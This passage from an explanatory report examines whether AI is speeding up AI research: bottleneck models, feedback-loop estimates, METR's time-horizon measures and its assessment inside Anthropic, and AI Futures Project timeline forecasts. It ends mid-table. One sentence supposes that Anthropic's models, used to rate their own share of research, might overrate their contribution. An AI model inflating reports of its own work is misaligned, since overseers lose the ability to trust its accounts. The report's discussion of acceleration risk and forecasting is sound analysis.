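The estimate of the software limits is a weak part of this forecast. In *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a LessWrong discussion of the work, one of the authors says he interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, then asked others to review the guesses. He accepts that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the range widens in both directions,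 an early halt should also become more likely.

All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research. They therefore assume that new ideas will get harder to find at the same rate for AI systems doing research as they did for people. AI might do better by reading every relevant paper, or worse by repeating the same mistake thousands of times.

### A fixed input can cap research

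The basic model treats labour as the only thing research needs. Suppose it also needs an input S that automated researchers cannot increase, and that research output is the harmonic mean of the two:

output = 2/(1/L + 1/S)

If L and S both start at 1, output is 1. With S unchanged, ten times as much labour raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount raises it above 2. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, a loop with capped research output eventually slows down, whatever the value of r in the basic model.

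The harmonic mean corresponds to a value of 0.5 for σ, the elasticity of substitution that Nordhaus used. If the inputs have equal weight in the formula and start at the same level, the cap on research output depends on σ as follows:

| σ | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

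In this model, any value of σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but the maximum speed-up varies enormously with σ. The bottleneck would be obvious almost at once if σ were 0.5, whereas at 0.9 research could speed up several hundredfold before the bottleneck limited it.

### Compute for experiments

For AI research, the most obvious fixed input is the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu derive how this changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research costs must exceed 1, so a labour share of one third would require r above 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any AI.

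They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and labour are easy substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. In this version the estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that extra labour could make up for a shortage of compute.

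Their alternative version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest models grow, experiments close to their size need more compute, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages even though each unit of compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

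Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later, very different estimate for 2024, in which experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs only 10%.

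The higher estimate depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 in their theory, though its margin of error includes 1.

The underlying disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a small test reliably predicts how a change will affect a huge model, careful planning can replace a lot of compute. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small models to large ones makes no difference to the condition, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the two lowest in the table of r, are discouraging. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year in large models but only 1.5-fold in small ones, small experiments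 may miss many of the improvements that matter.

Tasks that only people can do can hold back AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better software. Efficiency gains give AI more research labour from the same compute, while capability gains reduce the share of those tasks. The paper deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

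Capability gains matter because they can raise the cap on output. In the earlier example of Aghion and colleagues' formula, human researchers all moved to the tenth of tasks that had not been automated, and output could rise at most 100-fold. If better AI cut that share to a twentieth, the cap would rise to 400-fold. GovAI similarly reports that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate.

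### Human-made data as a fixed input

The supply of data could also limit the gains from better software. If an AI's capability were the harmonic mean of its software efficiency and its supply of human-made data, and the two started equal, software progress alone, however large, could at most double its capability.

A shortage of experiments would interrupt the loop by preventing capable AI researchers from finding better algorithms. A shortage of data would interrupt it later, by preventing better algorithms from producing more capable AI researchers.

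Cunningham and colleagues include data in their theoretical model as an input that could become a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's model includes only labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and the equation they fit to real figures has no term for data, so it doesn't measure the size of the bottleneck.

They also report evidence on both sides. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", which means it lets a model learn more from each token. If that continues, the effective supply of data will grow along with the software, and the cap will never apply, because the harmonic mean doubles when both of its inputs double.

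The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Developers filtered web pages better and spent heavily on material for the later stages of training. If he is right, historical estimates of r count gains from better data as gains from better algorithms, and automated researchers could match the old trend only by continuing to improve the data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering gave a one-time boost but that companies can probably produce more of the material for later training and automate some of that work.

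Data could also limit how widely an acceleration spreads. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Their condition for accelerating software depends only on the narrow abilities, so a lack of the "last-mile" data that other jobs need would not prevent that acceleration. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, though AI researchers might discover methods that learn from much less data, which would help in all fields.

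### How strong the feedback is now

The equation with r describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of today's loop, in which people still do much of the work. They ask whether it produces a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The strength of the loop is:

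strength = r × u × 6.5

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The 6.5 comes from Epoch's data on compute and capability, and means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Acceleration sustains itself if the strength exceeds 1. With r at 1, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research effort more than about 15% more productive.

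The paper estimates that productivity has actually risen by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, so the strength of the loop is about 0.56. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

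Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the result is:

| Assumption changed | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it must get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year (r = 2.1) | 1.18 | Already self-sustaining |
| Software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (r = 0.83) | 0.47 | 2.1 times |
| AI makes research 2 times as productive, not 4 | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
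| AI makes research 1.4 times as productive | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| AI multiplies labour by 4, but labour is a third of research costs | 0.19 | 5.3 times |

The productivity figures of 1.4 and 2 come from a survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They may suit the calculation better than the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. The last row may be the most realistic, because a tool that speeds up engineers does not give them more chips for experiments. The paper acknowledges that labour is only part of research but doesn't adjust the 9% figure to reflect this.

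An average over 16 points could hide a recent surge. If AI had made research only 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last six, the gain over those six would be about 16% a point, enough to cross the threshold.

The formula also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal proportional increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. An appendix to the paper gives an extreme example where capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, with A measuring the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 100 to 10,000 does not raise capability, so the loop would stop on a fixed stock of chips. But the appendix also suggests that their companies' growing supply of compute may have led researchers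 to algorithms of this kind. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones.

Once companies can buy more chips, revenue can strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money to pay for compute and data. In the paper's extended model, these economic effects add to the strength of the software loop, so the total could exceed 1 even if the software loop stayed at 0.56. Estimating these effects would require five more quantities, including how much economic output rises with AI capability, for which there is little direct evidence.

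### Naam's five to ten times

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He estimated that the loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, and to improve itself autonomously at some point. But he thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway unless somebody makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

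Naam supports this with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Without human help, the company's models completed only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time also took people about 15 minutes, and this length showed little sign of increasing between January and July 2026. Naam compares this with METR's coding tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about three hours. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

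That is good evidence that AI could not yet do the whole job alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time. Staff may also hand over harder work as the models improve, which would keep the success rate flat even as the models became more useful. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so the company evidently found more uses for them. But the share could have started very low, and devoting more compute to agents doesn't guarantee more discoveries.

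Naam's range is plausible under some of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions. In their formula, the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger if AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 ECI points. An alternative method in their paper, which can give the same answer, treats one more ECI point as equivalent to running about 16% to 35% more AI researchers, then weights that gain by the share of research spending that goes to running them. No company has published its share, but the loop would need to become about 5 to 10 times stronger if the share is 10%, and at most about twice as strong if it is 50%.

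This alternative method leaves out a benefit central to the models with r. More efficient software can make each AI researcher cheaper to run, so a company can afford more of them even if they are no more capable. Including this benefit would narrow the gap.

A gap of 5 to 10 times could also close quickly. Suppose r is 1, AI labour can substitute fairly easily for other inputs, and AI accounts for 10% to 20% of research effort. The strength of the loop is then 0.1 to 0.2, and full automation would multiply it by 5 to 10, bringing it to the threshold of 1. If experiments, data or human judgment limit research instead, the strength could level off well below 1. GovAI thinks newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, while Naam sees no sign of a sudden explosion soon.

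Companies could do a lot to settle the disagreement by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend tracking how research spending, compute and researchers' time are divided among different uses. They note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and give little information about whether AI can choose ideas worth testing.

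## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI already speeds up research. Outside groups can test released models, but only the companies know how their staff use AI and how good their unreleased models are. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying both, and its November report is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the speed-up from within a company.

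### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a large set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A simple version is:

odds of success = (h/t)ᵇ

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

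METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the 2026 update to the measure, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling in a little under four months.

These estimates treat the average time of the people who completed a task as exactly right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested what happens if those times are uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is more reliable because such an error changes every model's horizon by the same factor. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, all the horizons would be doubled, but they would still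 grow at the same rate. An error that varied with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not check this without METR's data.

In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and concluded that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

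Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that these shortfalls on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

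In the same month, by contrast, the AI blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Designing a good evaluation is more like choosing an experiment, which no program can check.

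### Acceleration before AI did much research

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not depend on estimates of human working time. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results on four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

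Epoch AI's published scores for individual models show the size of that effect. In December 2024, the best model without this training scored about 135, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 142. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, so the new method's gain equals roughly half a year of progress at that rate. AI was contributing little to AI research at the time, so an accelerating benchmark trend is poor evidence of a feedback loop unless other evidence connects the two.

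Revenue is another outside check, since customers presumably pay more for more useful models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share increases. If two companies start with revenues of 90 and 10 and grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

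### Counting code and asking staff

In June 2026, The Anthropic Institute reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May. The second figure counts Claude's code the same way whether Claude followed an engineer's detailed plan or solved the problem alone.

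Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how eight times as much code affects research. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried predicted that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In a simple version, if code accounts for a third of research output and the inputs can replace one another moderately well, eight times the code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, or 2. This assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. If the eightfold increase contains only four times as much useful code, output rises 1.6-fold. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

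Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Its estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the share would be inflated if they consistently overrated their own contribution.

Staff surveys have problems too. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a survey of its employees to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and leading framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion about risk because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility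 that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

People can misjudge even the direction of the effect. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but nothing suggests that people have become that much better at judging them. METR (2026) later ran its own larger, more detailed survey, which asked about the value of people's work in several ways so that the results would depend less on how respondents interpreted any one question.

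### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish real research assignments without human help. The first two rows below show the success rates for March and October 2026 from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The other two come from fitting the time horizon curve to those rates, using typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
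| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The agents got much better at long tasks but barely more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve to task lengths well below those OpenAI reported, but they are consistent with the 15 minutes Ramez Naam found in OpenAI's earlier data.

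This helps explain how OpenAI can report rapid progress while Naam sees very little. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, and so exaggerate what AI can do in a real workplace. He focuses on the 80% horizon at OpenAI, which grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would have predicted. But agents that often fail can still save time if researchers can spot the failures with little effort.

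TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the agents' work may look finished but contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run trained models.

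Researchers evidently find the agents useful. The median researcher's daily use would have cost an outside customer $2,400 in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means the agents make the remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6), but the question was hypothetical.

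### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and sent Anthropic a full report of roughly 100 pages. The company could remove any non-public information from the report before publication.

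Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it was able to see. The list included benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of past gains in algorithms and data efficiency, training compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped one planned part of the assessment midway, a check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR also acknowledged that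 it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, which gives it a reason to soften such criticism.

### Twice the earlier pace

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval covers statistical noise, but the estimate also depends on which models the calculation includes and what shape of trend it assumes:

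| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR gives two possible reasons why adding other developers lowers the estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast and mean that 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case Anthropic's figures could be the better guide to real progress.

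METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR calls these Models 2, 3 and 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thinks the report's main lesson is that the acceleration is clear only in models the public cannot use.

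The data might show a single jump instead of a lasting change in pace. Claude Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger family of models. When Anthropic released its next Opus model, it reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, while the new Opus was only 1 point above it. Mythos Preview's larger size could account for much of that jump without any faster research. But 5.8 points on top of a normal year's growth is only about 1.4 years of progress, so the jump can't explain all of METR's estimate.

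dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination fitted quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump.

None of these fits can show an intelligence explosion, in which the line would keep getting steeper, because a single year of models is too short a record. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased again, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from judging how strong those signs are.

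METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI. Most of its staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they disagreed among themselves and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Neither it nor OpenAI's figures show how fast AI is improving at work that depends on judgement.

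### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR says it is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have grown at its usual rate, which also contributed to the earlier pace. METR's statement doesn't cover the compute that researchers use for experiments.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If progress is now twice as fast as before, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2/1.2). The same calculation gives a multiplier of 1.2 if the overall pace has risen 1.3-fold, and 2.1 if it has tripled.

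The interviews suggest that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In informal polls on the company's internal chat, employees estimated that the most capable unreleased model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

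METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company as much. The figure of 12 could be right and still be compatible with METR's estimate. If labour accounts for a third of research costs and can replace compute moderately well, making labour 12 times as productive raises research output only about 2.3-fold.

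The result still surprised people who expected diminishing returns to offset most of the help from AI. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, includes METR's explanation that a marked acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in some input other than compute. AI labour may now be that input. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Zvi notes that many people moved their forecasts earlier after reading the report.

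### What METR found about data

METR looked for anything that might stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data. It "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" in any of them. But METR says it is not confident in this assessment, and that its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information.

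This is the best public evidence against the claim that a data shortage is about to halt AI progress, because METR had seen internal figures on data efficiency that outside estimates of the world's text can't include. But the finding covers only one company until about October 2027, and Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks. The published conclusion does not distinguish between human-written text, synthetic text and reinforcement learning tasks, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic still has plenty of text or has found ways to manage with less.

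The finding also doesn't guarantee that data would keep up if research accelerated again. A company might have enough data for a year at twice its old pace but run short at five times that pace. METR concludes that, without visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but says it may have missed something important.

### The missing evidence

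Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that this was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table describing in general terms what it had seen, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

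METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low or too high. The true acceleration could be greater if the recent increases in some growth rates continue, if further automation is close, or if AECI understates the growth in real-world effects, as it sometimes has. It could be smaller if METR has given too little weight to causes other than AI, or if progress on easily graded tasks exceeds progress elsewhere. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest figure look larger. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score so highly that further improvement is hard to see.

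The redactions matter more because Anthropic had recently given the public a more cautious account. In August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was technically accurate, but a reader would not have guessed from it that the company's best estimate was so close to two.

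METR also reviewed that August document and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

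Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He also pointed to METR's view that development could accelerate further by default.

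McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could worsen the risks by giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The safety argument is reasonable for details of training methods but less convincing for estimates of how much progress came from AI, since a competitor would learn little from a percentage. Anthropic also had a financial interest in what it disclosed, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

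He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress, including where it stood under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

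## Dated forecasts since AI 2027, and who disputes them

Within days, METR's report led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes the forecaster Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo did not expect AI even to automate coding until 2029, and Lifland did not expect it until 2032. The group publishes its reasons for each change, so readers can see how much each piece of evidence mattered.

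Its forecasts refer to four different milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
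- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A company could have an Automated Coder without a SAR if AI wrote all the code but people still had to decide which experiments to run. It could have a SAR without a TED-AI if its systems excelled at AI research but not at law or medicine.

### From AI 2027 to August 2026

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, is a fictional account of the following few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the plot. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then coding agents speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion. AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. To get training data, the fictional company in the story makes large amounts of synthetic data, filters it for quality, and spends billions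 of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks.

A story describes only one version of events, so its details are unlikely to all come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls putting the chance that AIs would adopt the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. The authors' median dates were also later than the story's, although most of the authors thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely time.

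In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting model behind AI 2027. *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

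By April 2026 those medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the change mainly to METR's time horizons, which their model extrapolated to the length an Automated Coder would need. New data led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

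A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each change shortens the forecast. Suppose AI starts with an 80% time horizon of one hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three years requires about 12.5 doublings, which take 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year shortens the forecast by another six months. In this example, about three quarters of the reduction comes from measurements and the rest from Kokotajlo's judgement of what the job requires.

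The group also compares the pace of AI progress with its story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75% as of July. In the story, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

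The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. "Uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work, was only 17% of what the story had predicted. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue, another sign of how useful their products are, had since exceeded the story's prediction.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods based on uplift and revenue, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. They preferred uplift. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up engineers today, U the factor an Automated Coder would provide, and d the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Then:

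months remaining = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. These values give 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. In April, Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4, which would move the date to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029.

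After weighing all three methods, the authors still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. The authors had also changed their model so that better algorithms take effect only after a company trains a new AI system with them, which made very fast explosions less likely in its results.

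### How the November update reaches 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The METR report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's central estimates that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. That is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If labour accounts for a third of research output and can replace compute moderately well, staff would have to be almost five times as productive (1.7³) to speed up research that much.

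In February, uplift was far behind the AI 2027 scenario. If a closely related measure was five months ahead of the scenario by November, then AI's contribution grew very quickly or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

The group used six methods to turn the new evidence into a date for a SAR:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
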